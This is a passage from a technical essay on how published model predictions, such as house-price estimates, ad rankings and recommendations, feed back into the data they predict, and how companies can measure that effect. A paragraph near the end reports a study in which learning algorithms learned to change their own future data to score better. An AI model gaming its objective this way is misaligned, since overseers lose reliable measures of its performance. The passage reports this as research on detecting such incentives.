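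Finally, all investors retrain on the changed market. Precision falls further, to 2.07, and the information the simple investor gets from the price drops back to 0.48. Much of the fall in precision comes from retraining by investors who never bought the better algorithm. Precision falls to 1.99 when only they retrain, but rises slightly, to 2.27, when only the upgraders do.

The better algorithm changes an investor's forecasts of both the payoff and the risk, and in this market too, the effect attributed to each change depends on which is counted first. Changing the payoff forecast lowers precision by 0.36 if it is counted first and by 0.47 if it is counted after the risk forecast. Shimao averages the effects over the two orders, which gives −0.42 for the payoff forecast and +0.21 for the risk forecast.

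In a second set of simulations, with neural networks, the market was still drifting when the experiment began, so Shimao also ran each market without the switch and subtracted the change in that run. On this measure, precision fell by 8.5 percent in total when the whole group switched. The immediate impact was −6.75 points. Retraining contributed −3.00 points among investors who had not switched and +0.63 among those who had, and the interaction contributed +0.65. These averages come from only three training runs, so the smaller terms are uncertain.

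Subtracting the results of the market without the switch is the comparison that defines induced shift. A simulation makes this easy because it can run both markets. Shimao also keeps the underlying economy the same throughout, so none of these changes is intrinsic.

The same stages apply to housing. Suppose a group of homes is worth 100 and reliance is 0.5. A new model estimates the homes' price by taking the average of recent sales and adding 4 for their pools, although the average already includes the pools' value.

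| Stage | Displayed estimate | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate impact | 104 | 102 |
| One round later, same model | 106 | 103 |
| After many rounds, same model | 108 | 104 |
| First round after retraining | 104 | 102 |

When the company retrains, it learns that recent sales predict prices best without the extra 4. Estimates and prices then drift back to 100. Half of the peak induced shift arose after the launch, while the model stayed the same. An analyst who measured the effect only in the first weeks would have missed that half. The platform in Malik and Manzoor's model retrains in every round, so there is no separate stage in which the shift grows while the platform's model is fixed.

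### What shift-attribution tools can tell

Companies already have tools for finding out why a model has become less accurate. One of them, DISDE, was designed to separate covariate shift from concept shift (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*). In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts whether people have a job is right 70 percent of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, but only 61 percent in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict (covariate shift), or people of the same kind may be employed at different rates there (concept shift).

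Some kinds of people are common in only one of the states, so DISDE first constructs a shared population, S, from the kinds that are common in both. It then splits the rise in average loss between the old data, P, and the new data, Q, into three terms:

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

R_P and R_Q are the average losses for a given kind of person under the old and the new relation between inputs and outcomes. Only the relation changes in the middle term, so that term measures concept shift. The outer terms measure covariate shift because only the population changes in them.

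A model trained at the start predicts 100 for the homes that rose from 100 to 105, so its squared error goes from 0 to 25. The homes have not changed, so DISDE correctly attributes all 25 to concept shift. The result is the same for the lagging estimate and the inflated one, because DISDE works from the same homes and prices in both cases. The result therefore does not show whether buyers' tastes or the company's estimates caused the shift.

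More detailed tools have the same limit. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also measures how much each variable contributes to the covariate and concept terms. In its hospital example, a few diagnoses might account for most of a model's loss of accuracy. The staff would still have to find out whether the patients differ or doctors record the diagnoses differently, since the remedies are not the same. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) adds a search for subgroups in which accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount. Such a search might single out homes with a pool, but it would not show whether buyers had come to like pools more or the displayed estimates had run high for those homes.

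Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) show in *Why did the Model Fail?* that the problem is not limited to one tool. They describe two systems in which a model's loss rises by the same amount. In one, a change in the outcome causes the change in the inputs, and in the other the inputs cause the outcome. The correct attribution of the rise differs between the two systems, and data alone generally cannot show which system is the real one. Their method therefore requires a causal diagram in which every variable is observed. In a housing market, however, nobody observes a home's true value, which is one cause of its price.

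Adding the displayed estimate to the data separates the two histories, since the estimate changed in only one of them, but this is not enough to split a shift correctly. Suppose the true value and the estimate both rise from 100 to 110, and the price also rises by 10. The estimate is right at both dates, so the whole rise is intrinsic. With a reliance of 0.5, the method of Budhathoki and colleagues would still attribute 5 of the 10 to the change in the estimate.

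The mismatch arises because companies normally use these tools to compare data from two dates, while the definition of induced shift compares a market that has estimates with one that does not. A company could reduce the mismatch by hiding its estimates for some homes and comparing their sales with those of similar homes whose estimates were shown on the same dates. DISDE would then show which part of the data the display had changed, provided that the prices of homes with hidden estimates did not depend on the estimates shown for neighboring homes.

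## Estimating how much of a shift the model caused

To divide a price change into intrinsic and induced shift, a company has to know either what homes would have sold for without its estimates or how strongly the estimates move prices. It cannot learn either from the correlation between estimates and prices, because homes with high estimates are mostly better homes and would sell for more even if nobody looked at the estimates.

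*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from the search engine Bing. Users clicked on the second ad on 7.5 percent of pages where the top ad had a high predicted click rate, and on 6.2 percent of pages where the top ad had a low one. But among pages whose second ads had similar predicted click rates, a strong top ad went with fewer clicks on the second. People who want to buy something probably click more on every ad, which would explain the higher overall rate. An analyst can adjust for the common causes she knows about, but she needs random variation to account for unknown ones.

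### Hiding estimates at random

Suppose a company hides its website's estimates for a random sample of homes. These homes are worth as much on average as the rest, so their average sale price is an estimate of the true value. In the earlier example of the lagging estimate, homes with hidden estimates would rise from 100 to 110 and the others from 100 to 105. With the inflated estimate, homes with hidden estimates would stay at 100 while the others rose to 105. The rise among homes with hidden estimates is the intrinsic shift, and the change in the gap between the two groups is the induced shift. The company needs only the sale prices of both groups at both dates and does not have to assume a pricing rule.

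Hiding the estimates is less useful for measuring how much people rely on them. If the errors in the estimates average out to zero, the two groups sell for the same average price regardless of how much people rely on the estimates.

The comparison is also misleading if owners with flattering estimates list more often, because the homes sold in the two groups then differ. The company should therefore also compare how many homes are listed in each group. Any difference is an induced covariate shift, which prices alone would not reveal.

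### Adding small random errors

A company can instead leave every estimate visible and add a small random error to it. Suppose it raises the estimates of half the homes by 2 percent and lowers the rest by 2 percent. The average true value is the same in both groups, so it drops out of the pricing rule when the company subtracts one group's average price from the other's:

reliance = difference in average sale price / difference in average displayed estimate

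For $400,000 homes with otherwise accurate estimates, the groups see estimates of $408,000 and $392,000. If the homes sell for $401,200 and $398,800 on average, reliance is the $2,400 difference in sale prices divided by the $16,000 difference in estimates, or 0.15. Malik and Manzoor calculated their 15 percent similarly, dividing a 2.22 percent difference in sale prices by a 14.2 percent difference in Zestimates, but they used Zillow's algorithm updates as a natural experiment instead of adding errors.

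The effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in prices. In Malik and Manzoor's regression on 2,414 sales, the residual spread in log price was 0.157, so a typical home sold for about 16 percent more or less than the regression predicted. Errors of ±2 percent put the two groups' estimates 0.04 apart in logs, and a reliance of 0.15 turns this into a price difference of 0.006. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company needs

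n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.157² / d²

sales in each group. For d = 0.006, that is about 10,700. The number changes quickly with the size of the errors and with reliance.

| Errors added | Sales per group, reliance 0.05 | Reliance 0.15 | Reliance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 percent | 387,000 | 43,000 | 3,900 |
| ±2 percent | 96,700 | 10,700 | 970 |
| ±5 percent | 15,500 | 1,700 | 155 |

If one home in thirty sells each year, a company that wants 21,400 sales within a year has to add errors to about 640,000 estimates. Zillow could do that with well under 1 percent of its homes, but a small website could not.

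Even then, the company would learn little more than that reliance is above zero. With 10,700 sales per group, the 95 percent confidence interval around an estimate of 0.15 runs from about 0.05 to 0.25. Narrowing it to between 0.10 and 0.20 takes about 47,000 sales per group. That precision matters for recovering true values mainly when reliance is high.

Adjusting for the list price reduces the residual spread to 0.115, so the company needs fewer sales to measure the effect. But the adjustment also removes part of that effect, because sellers look at the estimate when they choose a list price.

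The experiment also costs some of the people in it money. A 2 percent error on a $400,000 home moves its expected price by $1,200, in favour of either the buyer or the seller. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) points out that companies may avoid random predictions to protect users or the value of their service, and that in lending, random credit scores would mean random interest rates. The experiment also measures only how people respond to small errors. Buyers who accept an estimate that is 2 percent too high may ignore one that is 30 percent too high.

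### Predicting other display rules

A company can use data from one experiment to estimate the effects of display rules it never tried. Bottou and colleagues did this with Bing's reserves, the minimum scores that ads must reach to appear above the search results. For each page, they multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and lay between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95 percent of cases. They collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. To predict the effects of higher reserves, they gave more weight to pages with high multipliers. Each page's weight was the probability of its multiplier under the new rule divided by the probability of the same multiplier under the rule in use.

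In the housing experiment, half the homes had estimates 2 percent too high and sold for $401,200 on average, while the rest sold for $398,800. Suppose the company wants to know what the average price would have been if 80 percent of the estimates had been 2 percent too high. It gives the homes with high estimates a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the others a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and gets a weighted average of $400,720. It cannot predict the effect of estimates that are 10 percent too high, because no home in the data had an estimate that high.

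Bottou and colleagues' predictions closely matched the results from a separate set of pages with reserves about 18 percent lower. The random multipliers slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The predictions became very uncertain for reserves far from those in the data, where a few pages with huge weights would determine the estimate. Bottou and colleagues therefore dropped those pages and widened the confidence interval to account for the omission.

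### Measuring feedback into the next estimate

The experiments above stop at the sale price. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, measure the whole loop, from today's published prediction to tomorrow's. They define feedback as the difference between a model's next prediction and the one it would have made had it never published anything. Their method is to add random noise to the published predictions and see whether the next predictions move with it. If feedback is linear, its slope is

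β = covariance(next prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

Trends and changing tastes also affect the next prediction, but they are unrelated to the noise, so they don't bias the slope. The analyst doesn't need to know what route the feedback takes. This is useful in a search engine, where many models use one another's output and engineers may not know what would happen if they switched one off.

Precision depends on how large the noise is compared with the natural variation in the next prediction:

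variance of the estimated β = natural variance / (n × variance of the noise)

Suppose the next estimate for a group of homes typically differs by 4 percent from what an analyst would predict from the current one, and the company adds noise of 1 percent. The company then needs 6,400 groups to estimate β with a standard error of 0.05, or four times as many if it halves the noise.

In housing, the noise added to estimates must be shared across comparable homes. Suppose the prices of 25 homes determine each other's next estimates, and reliance is 0.15. Raising one home's estimate by $8,000 adds $1,200 to its price if it sells, but $48 to the average of the 25 prices, so the slope is 0.006. Raising all 25 estimates by $8,000 adds $1,200 to the average, so the slope is 0.15. A company that added separate noise to each home's estimate and looked at that home's next estimate would find a slope that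 looks harmless and miss the shared errors that cause the lasting damage.

Wager and colleagues tested the method only on simulated feedback. They first added this feedback to historical logs from a search-engine classifier, using about 100,000 data points, half to fit the classifier and half to run the simulation for five periods. The feedback followed half a dozen rules that broke the method's assumptions, but the estimated curve still had roughly the right shape. In further simulations that met the assumptions, the method recovered six different feedback patterns, including one with no feedback.

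*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) names two assumptions behind the method, both of which fit housing poorly. The first is that feedback depends only on the latest published prediction. But Zillow shows the history of a home's Zestimate, and a seller may remember last year's figure. The second is that feedback is additive, meaning that a given published prediction adds the same amount whatever the model would otherwise have predicted. In the housing model, the estimate adds α(z − v) to the price, so the amount depends on the true value.

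This matters when a company uses the measured slope to remove feedback. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* subtracts the slope times the published prediction. With the lagging estimate, this leaves 105 − 50 = 55, which the company still has to divide by 0.5, as in the recovery formula, to get the true value. The subtraction worked in a simulation that satisfied both assumptions, with 100,000 items and 52 weekly predictions. With little noise, the corrected predictions were at first about as inaccurate as uncorrected ones, but their error soon fell.

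The noise method also cannot detect feedback that is the same for every prediction. If showing estimates made buyers more confident and raised all prices by 3 percent, that increase would not vary with the noise, so the measured feedback would leave it out. An experiment that hides estimates could detect it.

### Contamination between homes

All these experiments assume that a home's price depends only on its own estimate, but a buyer who finds no estimate for one home can look up the estimate for the house next door.

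Suppose the homes in a neighbourhood are truly worth $400,000 and every estimate is $10,000 too high. Homes with visible estimates sell for $401,500. Buyers of homes with hidden estimates give a weight of 0.10 to the neighbours' estimates, so those homes sell for $401,000. The experiment therefore shows an effect of $500, a third of the real $1,500. The company would also take $401,000 as the true value, so if the error arose during the year, it would report $1,000 of induced shift as a change in tastes.

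Random errors have the same problem. If the estimate for one home is 2 percent too high and the estimate for the home next door is 2 percent too low, a buyer who looks at both is less misled than if both were too high. The experiment therefore understates the effect of the company making the same mistake across a whole neighbourhood.

Companies can reduce contamination by hiding or changing estimates for entire neighbourhoods, but they then need more sales, because local news and fashions affect all the homes in a neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods have 50 sales each and 5 percent of the residual variance is common to a neighbourhood, the company needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many sales. The requirement rises from 10,700 sales per group to about 37,000, from about 740 neighbourhoods. Some contamination would remain, since buyers also compare neighbourhoods.

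Effects on the whole market are even harder to estimate. If estimates draw more buyers into the market everywhere, prices rise in both groups, and comparing the groups misses that rise. Bottou and colleagues faced the same limit with ads. They randomised page by page without regard to who was searching, so their predictions ignored how users and advertisers would react to the change over time. Several advertisers compete in each auction, and Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to run a controlled experiment on users and advertisers at once. They suggest instead modelling how advertisers would adjust their bids after a very small change in the system, on the assumption that advertisers maximise their own gains.

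### What past records can show

Experiments are slow and sometimes unacceptable, so a company may prefer to use the records it already has. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ask when records of features, displayed predictions and outcomes are enough to work out how a prediction affects the outcome. If they are enough, the company can use ordinary machine learning to train a second model that predicts the sale price from a home's features and its displayed estimate. It then changes the estimate in the model's input and sees how the predicted price changes.

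This generally fails when the displayed estimate is a fixed function of the same features. Suppose homes are worth $200 per square foot, the website estimates $210, and reliance is 0.15. Every home then sells for $201.50 per square foot. An analyst who does not know the true value can explain these prices with any reliance below 1.

| Assumed reliance | Implied true value per square foot | Predicted price per square foot |
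|---|---|---|
| 0 | $201.50 | $201.50 |
| 0.15 | $200.00 | $201.50 |
| 0.5 | $193.00 | $201.50 |
| 0.9 | $125.00 | $201.50 |

We could tell these explanations apart only if two homes of the same size had different estimates, and no two do. More sales of the same kind would not help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of predictions cannot be determined in this situation without further assumptions, and describe three conditions under which it can.

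The simplest approach uses randomness in the predictions. If homes with the same features sometimes get different estimates by chance, the analyst can compare their prices to measure the estimate's effect. Some companies already add noise to their output to protect privacy, and that noise would work here. The analyst can then predict the effect of a new model, as long as any estimate it would show for a given kind of home was also possible under the old model.

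A fixed model's effect can also be estimated if the model is more complicated than the relation between features and outcomes. Suppose true value rises in a straight line with floor area, but the website's estimate also contains 0.005 times the area squared. Any curve in sale prices must then come from people following the estimate. If prices contain 0.00075 times the area squared, reliance is 0.00075/0.005, or 0.15. This result depends on the assumption that true value is a straight line. If true value also contained 0.001 times the area squared, prices would contain 0.0016 times the area squared at the same reliance, and the calculation would give 0.32 instead of 0.15.

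When predictions jump between distinct values, the analyst can also compare homes on either side of a jump. Suppose a website rounds its estimates to the nearest $10,000. Homes with unrounded estimates of $404,900 and $405,100 are nearly identical, but their displayed estimates are $400,000 and $410,000. If the homes displayed at $410,000 sell for $1,500 more, reliance is again 0.15. The comparison is convincing for homes close to the cut-off. To apply the result to other homes, the analyst has to assume that a home's features and its estimate have separate, additive effects on the price.

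Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census data about incomes, with simulated effects of predictions on outcomes. When the displayed predictions came from a fixed linear model, giving the second model access to them made its forecasts worse, because it learned to copy the old predictions. With any one of the three conditions in place, even just a little noise, access to the predictions made its forecasts about as accurate as if it had trained on data from the new model. The errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers advise changing a deployed model in small steps.

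Housing records pose problems that the tests leave out. Buyers may know about a damp basement that the records don't mention, and the estimate may reflect it through the home's last sale price. The basement then lowers both the estimate and the price, and the second model would mistake part of its effect for reliance on the estimate. Retraining gives the same home different estimates over the years, but the changes aren't random, because estimates follow past prices, which follow tastes. If a home's true value and estimate both rise by 10, its price rises by 10 however much buyers rely on the estimate. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that predictions don't change which people or homes appear in the data, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome.

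### Comparing several deployed models

The estimates may also affect who decides to sell. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of choice, mainly through the example of a labour market in which workers decide whether to acquire a skill. A worker acquires the skill if the wage gain she expects exceeds her cost of training, and the employer's hiring threshold determines that gain. By observing how many workers acquire the skill under several thresholds, the employer can work out how training costs vary among workers and predict how many would acquire the skill under a new one.

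Suppose homeowners list their homes when the expected gain from selling exceeds their private cost of moving. If 4 percent list when the estimated gain is $20,000 and 6 percent list when it is $30,000, then 2 percent of owners have moving costs between those amounts. If a model estimated the gain at $25,000, between 4 and 6 percent would list.

The method of Bracale and colleagues uses the share of people who chose each action under each model and the benefit of each action. It assumes that the model changes the data only through a limited set of actions, and that the costs stay the same from one model to the next. If a local employer closed between two versions of the website's model, more owners would have reason to move, and the company would wrongly attribute the extra listings to its estimates. Several deployments help separate induced from intrinsic shift only if tastes and circumstances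 do not change at the same time as the model.

### Removing feedback from a table of ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover people's own preferences from a single table of ratings, with no dates and no record of what the system recommended. Deconvolution means undoing a known kind of distortion. Here, the distortion comes from a system that recommends items similar to those a user already likes, after which the user's ratings of those items enter the table and lead to further recommendations. Adding up the rounds gives

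R_obs = R_true + c × R_true × S + c² × R_true × S² + …

R_obs is the observed table, with a row for each user and a column for each item. R_true is the table that would exist without recommendations, S measures how similar the items are, and c is the average rate at which recommendations turn into ratings. The second term adds ratings for items similar to those people chose for themselves, and later terms add ratings from recommendations that built on earlier ones.

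A table of ratings is a sum of patterns, such as a liking for science fiction, each with a strength σ. If the similarities come from the true ratings, feedback leaves the patterns themselves unchanged but alters their strengths:

σ_obs = σ_true / (1 − c × σ_true²)

With c = 0.5, a weak pattern with a true strength of 0.5 appears as 0.57, while a strong one with a true strength of 1 appears as 2, so feedback makes common tastes look much more common. An analyst who knows c can solve the equation for the true strengths and rebuild the table, but wrongly assuming c = 0.25 would give an estimate of 1.24 for the strong pattern instead of 1.

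The equation replaces the choices of many users with one average rate, and it assumes that the system recommends by similarity and that underlying tastes stay fixed. A widespread taste looks the same as a weaker one that the system has amplified, and only the assumed value of c separates them. The result is also a level at one date, so to measure a shift, an analyst would need tables from two dates and the right value of c for each. Housing data does not suit the method, because a home has one price at a time instead of ratings from many people.

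### Modelling how tastes would have changed

Carroll and colleagues allow for tastes that change without the recommender's influence. They infer users' tastes from logs of the items that each user saw and chose, assuming that people tend to choose what they like. They then train a model to predict how a user's tastes change after she sees particular items. They can run this model with their baseline, the random recommender, and again with the recommender they want to assess. The difference between the predicted tastes is an estimate of the induced shift.

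Suppose the model has learned that a user's interest in cooking videos moves a tenth of the way towards their share of her feed each week. She starts with an interest of 40 percent. After ten weeks, a random feed with 50 percent cooking videos would bring her to 46.5 percent, and a feed with 90 percent would bring her to 72.6 percent. The natural change is therefore 6.5 points, and the recommender has added another 26. With a learned rate of a twentieth, the estimate of the recommender's contribution would be only 16 points.

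Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The trained model estimated those tastes well and was also effective at predicting how the users would respond to new recommenders. Nobody can run the same check on real users, since their tastes are visible only through their choices. If people click on things they don't like, the model will infer the wrong tastes from the start. It also can't learn how people respond to kinds of feeds that never appear in the logs.

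### Detecting drift that a model causes

Companies often monitor their models with drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when new data differs from the old or when errors increase. Fybish and Susnjak call drift caused by the model itself "performative drift" and treat it as a kind of concept drift. An ordinary detector cannot tell performative drift from a change in tastes, and neither can the attribution tools described earlier.

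To detect drift caused by its model, a company has to connect changes in the data to changes in what it displayed. Wager and colleagues propose running their noise method continuously as an early warning, because a harmless-looking change elsewhere in a system can create a new feedback loop. A website could also raise its estimates by 1 percent in half of its neighbourhoods one quarter and in the other half the next. There is no reason for tastes or mortgage rates to follow this pattern, so if prices follow it, the estimates are moving them.

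Such a detector would be slow. If the estimates differed by 1 percent and sales were independent, the company would need about 172,000 sales per group to detect a reliance of 0.15, but only 15,500 to detect a reliance of 0.5. The detector would therefore be better for warning that reliance has become dangerous than for measuring ordinary reliance.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a learning algorithm will change its own data to score better. The algorithm predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero would be the best prediction for both if predictions didn't affect the numbers. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable, which reduces later errors. Algorithms trained in the ordinary way learned to predict zero, while those trained by repeatedly copying the best performers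 from a group of models often learned to predict more than 0.5. A company can use the test to check a training method before deployment, but the test does not measure drift in market data. A pricing model could pass it and still cause a large shift because people believe its estimates.

### Historical and deployment risk

Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, explains why a trading algorithm's accuracy on past data cannot show how much of a shift it caused. He distinguishes a forecaster's historical risk, its average loss when nobody acts on its forecasts, from its deployment risk, its average loss when people trade on them. The difference between the two is the feedback gap. A model can have a low historical risk and a high deployment risk because trades based on its forecasts change the prices it predicts.

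Schmitt proves that historical data without trades by the algorithm cannot reveal the deployment risk. In his simplest case,

next price change = μ + β × action + noise

where μ is what the market would do anyway, the action is the algorithm's trade, and β is the market's response. If the action was always zero, the data look the same for every β. Suppose the forecaster predicts μ perfectly, μ has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the trade equals the forecast. The historical risk is 0.25. The deployment risk is 0.25 if β is zero but 1.25 if β is either 1 or −1. A longer history would improve the estimate of μ and reveal nothing about β.

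The ranking of two models can also change when people trade on their forecasts. In Schmitt's example, a bold model forecasts the full signal and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of it. On historical data, the bold model has the lower risk, at 0.25 compared with 0.81. When people trade on a forecast, their trades push the price against it, and the bold model's forecasts prompt larger trades. Once adoption passes about 44 percent, the cautious model has the lower risk, and at full adoption its risk is 0.42 compared with 2.07 for the bold model. The market in this example is invented, so the results show that rankings can reverse but not how often they do.

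Randomising trades makes β measurable. Schmitt derives a limit on the error in the estimated deployment risk. The limit shrinks with more data and is larger when the trades vary little. His result covers a linear response over a short period. In real markets, large trades move prices less than in proportion to their size, so a linear estimate would be biased. The result also does not predict where a market ends up after traders adapt. If the trades are small or the market barely responds to them, the feedback gap is small and historical risk is a reasonable guide.

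For housing, sales from before a website launched its estimates would show how people valued homes then, but not how much they would later rely on the estimates. Sales from after the launch reflect that reliance, but they can't show how people would value homes without the estimates if everyone could see them and the website never changed how it produced them. To separate the two, exposure to the estimates has to differ between homes or dates for reasons unrelated to the homes' value. In Schmitt's example, trades push prices away from the forecast, whereas home buyers and sellers pull prices towards the estimate, so a housing model's deployment risk can be lower than its historical risk.

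## Why measured accuracy improves when true accuracy does not

Companies that publish estimates score them against sale prices, which the estimates have already influenced. In the earlier example, the estimate was $10,000 too high but missed the sale price by only $8,500, because people's reliance on it had raised the price by $1,500.

### Scoring an estimate against prices it has moved

As before, the sale price p is v + α(z − v) + noise. Subtracting it from the estimate gives

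z − p = (1 − α)(z − v) − noise

Reliance shrinks both parts of this gap. The price moves towards the estimate, so only a fraction 1 − α of the estimate's error remains visible. The noise shrinks as well, and in Malik and Manzoor's model its variance is (1 − α)² × δ × private valuation error. Private valuation error is the variance of people's own valuations around the true value, and δ is the share of that disagreement left in sale prices after buyers and sellers have dealt with one another. In the simple version of the model, δ is 1/6. The estimate's error and the noise are unrelated, so their variances add:

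measured error = (1 − α)² × (true error + δ × private valuation error)

All three errors are variances, so their square roots give typical errors in dollars. Suppose the estimates typically differ from the true value by $20,000, and people's own valuations by $10,000.

| Reliance α | Typical true error | Typical measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $20,400 |
| 0.15 | $20,000 | $17,400 |
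| 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,200 |
| 0.9 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $0 |

If nobody uses the estimates, the company slightly understates its accuracy, because sale prices scatter around true values. It begins to overstate its accuracy once reliance passes 0.02 in this example, or 0.07 if the estimates are as accurate as people's own valuations. From its scores alone, the company could not tell whether reliance had risen to 0.5 or whether nobody relied on the estimates and a better model had cut their true error to about $9,400.

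Testing a model on sales it was not trained on, the usual guard against inflated accuracy scores, does not help here because the buyers and sellers in those sales also saw the estimate. Malik and Manzoor note that this test would be the right way to measure confidence if there were no feedback. They suspect that feedback made Zillow's ranges too narrow before a June 2021 update.

The same bias can make a company reject a better model. Suppose a home is worth $400,000, the website shows $420,000, and reliance is 0.6, so the home sells for $412,000. The displayed estimate misses the sale price by $8,000, while an unpublished model that got the true value right would miss the sale price by $12,000. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the unpublished one scores better only if its mean squared error, measured against true value, is less than 1 − 2α times that of the displayed one, where α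 is reliance. At a reliance of 0.15, that error has to be more than 30 percent lower. At 0.5 or more, even a perfect model cannot score better.

### How reported accuracy raises reliance

So far reliance has been a fixed number. Malik and Manzoor assume that people choose it by comparing their own error with the one the platform reports:

α = private valuation error / (private valuation error + measured error)

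This is the standard way to combine two independent estimates, and it would be correct if the measured error were the true error. People give the displayed estimate half the weight if its measured error equals their own error, and a fifth if its measured error is four times their own.

Let k be the measured error before the platform displays anything, divided by the private valuation error. Suppose also that reliance leaves the true error unchanged, which is nearly right if the errors of similar homes are independent. The measured error is then (1 − α)² × k × private valuation error, and the rule becomes

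α = 1 / (1 + k(1 − α)²)

An equilibrium is a reliance that reproduces itself. Full reliance always does. If everyone follows the estimate, the measured error is zero, and an estimate with no reported error gets all the weight. Dividing out that solution leaves

α(1 − α) = 1/k

The left side is at most 1/4, so another equilibrium exists only if k is at least 4. In the next table, people start with a reliance of zero and update it each time the platform reports a new error.

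| Round | k = 5 | k = 4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Long run | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1 |

Malik and Manzoor give an example with k = 4 and $1 million homes, where the typical private error is $10,000 and the typical measured error before display is $20,000. By the time reliance settles at 0.5, the measured error has halved to $10,000, but the true error is still just under $20,000.

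If anything pushes reliance slightly above that equilibrium of 0.5, it keeps rising to 1. With k = 5, reliance returns to 0.28 if it starts below 0.72 and rises to 1 if it starts above. A platform that reported too small an error for a while could therefore push reliance above 0.72. Reversing this is harder, because after a small loss of trust at full reliance, prices are still very close to the estimates, so the next reported error is tiny and trust returns.

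A k of 4 means that the model's typical measured error is twice people's own. People end up ignoring their own judgement whenever the model's error is below that level, even if it is larger than theirs. At k = 2, for example, the model's error is typically 1.4 times theirs.

Improving a model therefore makes full reliance more likely. Suppose private errors are typically $10,000. Reliance on a model with a measured error of $22,400 before display settles at 0.28. If engineers cut that error to $19,000 by adding data, k falls to 3.6 and reliance eventually climbs to 1, which can leave sellers worse off than with no model. Larger private errors also lower k, so the markets where people most need an estimate are also the most likely to end in full reliance.

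### Whether feedback raises the true error

Malik and Manzoor's first proposition, that feedback always raises the true error, rests on the sign error mentioned earlier. To find out when the true error really does rise, write T for the true error when nobody uses the estimates, E for the private valuation error, and n for the number of sales in a group of similar homes. Their equation for the true error at reliance α can then be written as

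true error = [T − α(2 − α)δE/n] / (1 − α²/n)

The paper sets the denominator to 1 because n is large. Its next line has a plus sign where this equation has its first minus sign. The appendix has no separate proof of the proposition.

With the denominator restored, the true error rises only if

T/E > δ(2 − α)/α

This condition does not depend on group size. At a reliance of 0.15, feedback makes the estimates worse only if their error variance is more than about 2.1 times that of people's own valuations. The threshold falls to 0.5 at a reliance of 0.5, and to 1/6 at full reliance. But group size does limit how much feedback can raise the error variance. With 25 sales to a group, the increase is never more than about 4 percent.

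The proposition is true wherever reliance follows the rule and settles below 1, because k at those equilibria equals 1/(α(1 − α)), which is always large enough to meet the condition. The estimates therefore get worse there, but only very slightly and not for the reason the paper gives.

Most of the other results about accuracy still hold after the correction. The measured error still falls as reliance rises, and the proof becomes simpler. The measured error remains below the true error at every equilibrium, and the threshold of 4 changes by only about 1 percent. The paper does not seem to have a corrected version. EconPapers, an index of economics research, still lists Malik and Manzoor's article as a working paper, and the project's web page, *ai in housing market*, lists conference talks on it from 2022 and 2023 but no journal publication.

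Feedback may also affect how finely a company groups homes in its model, because the company picks the grouping with the lowest measured error. At a reliance of 0.5, the noise in sale prices has a quarter of its original variance, so averages over a few sales look more dependable and smaller groups score better. With fewer sales in each group, old errors cancel out less. Malik and Manzoor point this out but keep the group size fixed in their results.

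The assumption that errors are independent matters more than the correction. When similar homes share one estimate, reliance can raise the true error a great deal. Suppose that all of the error is drift in the group's value, that there are many sales, and that k is 3. With private errors of $10,000, the typical error before the estimate is displayed is $16,800 when measured against true value and $17,300 as the company measures it. Reliance then settles at about 0.51, whereas it would climb to 1 if errors were independent. At that point the true error has risen 16 percent, to $19,600, but the company could report that it had nearly halved its errors, because the measured error has fallen to $9,800.

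Reliance stays below 1 in this example because the growing true error slows the measured error's fall toward zero. With a shared estimate, equilibria below full reliance exist for any k above about 2.2, rather than only for k above 4. Shared errors therefore make full reliance less likely but more harmful, because under full reliance the true error grows without limit.

### Users who know about the loop

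One reply is that sensible people would realize the reported accuracy is misleading. Malik and Manzoor consider sellers who somehow know the true error and use it in the rule instead of the measured error. Reliance then settles at 0.35 for k = 2, 0.21 for k = 4 and 0.17 for k = 5. Reliance no longer reinforces itself, because relying more on the estimates does not make them look more accurate to someone who knows the true error.

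The platform's scores remain misleading even in this market. With k = 2 and private errors of $10,000, the typical true error is $13,500, but the platform measures $9,100. A user could correct for this if she knew how much everyone else relied on the estimate. At a reliance of 0.15, she would divide the reported typical error by 0.85. Zillow's reported error of 7.2 percent for off-market homes would become about 8.5 percent, roughly what it would have measured if nobody had seen its estimates.

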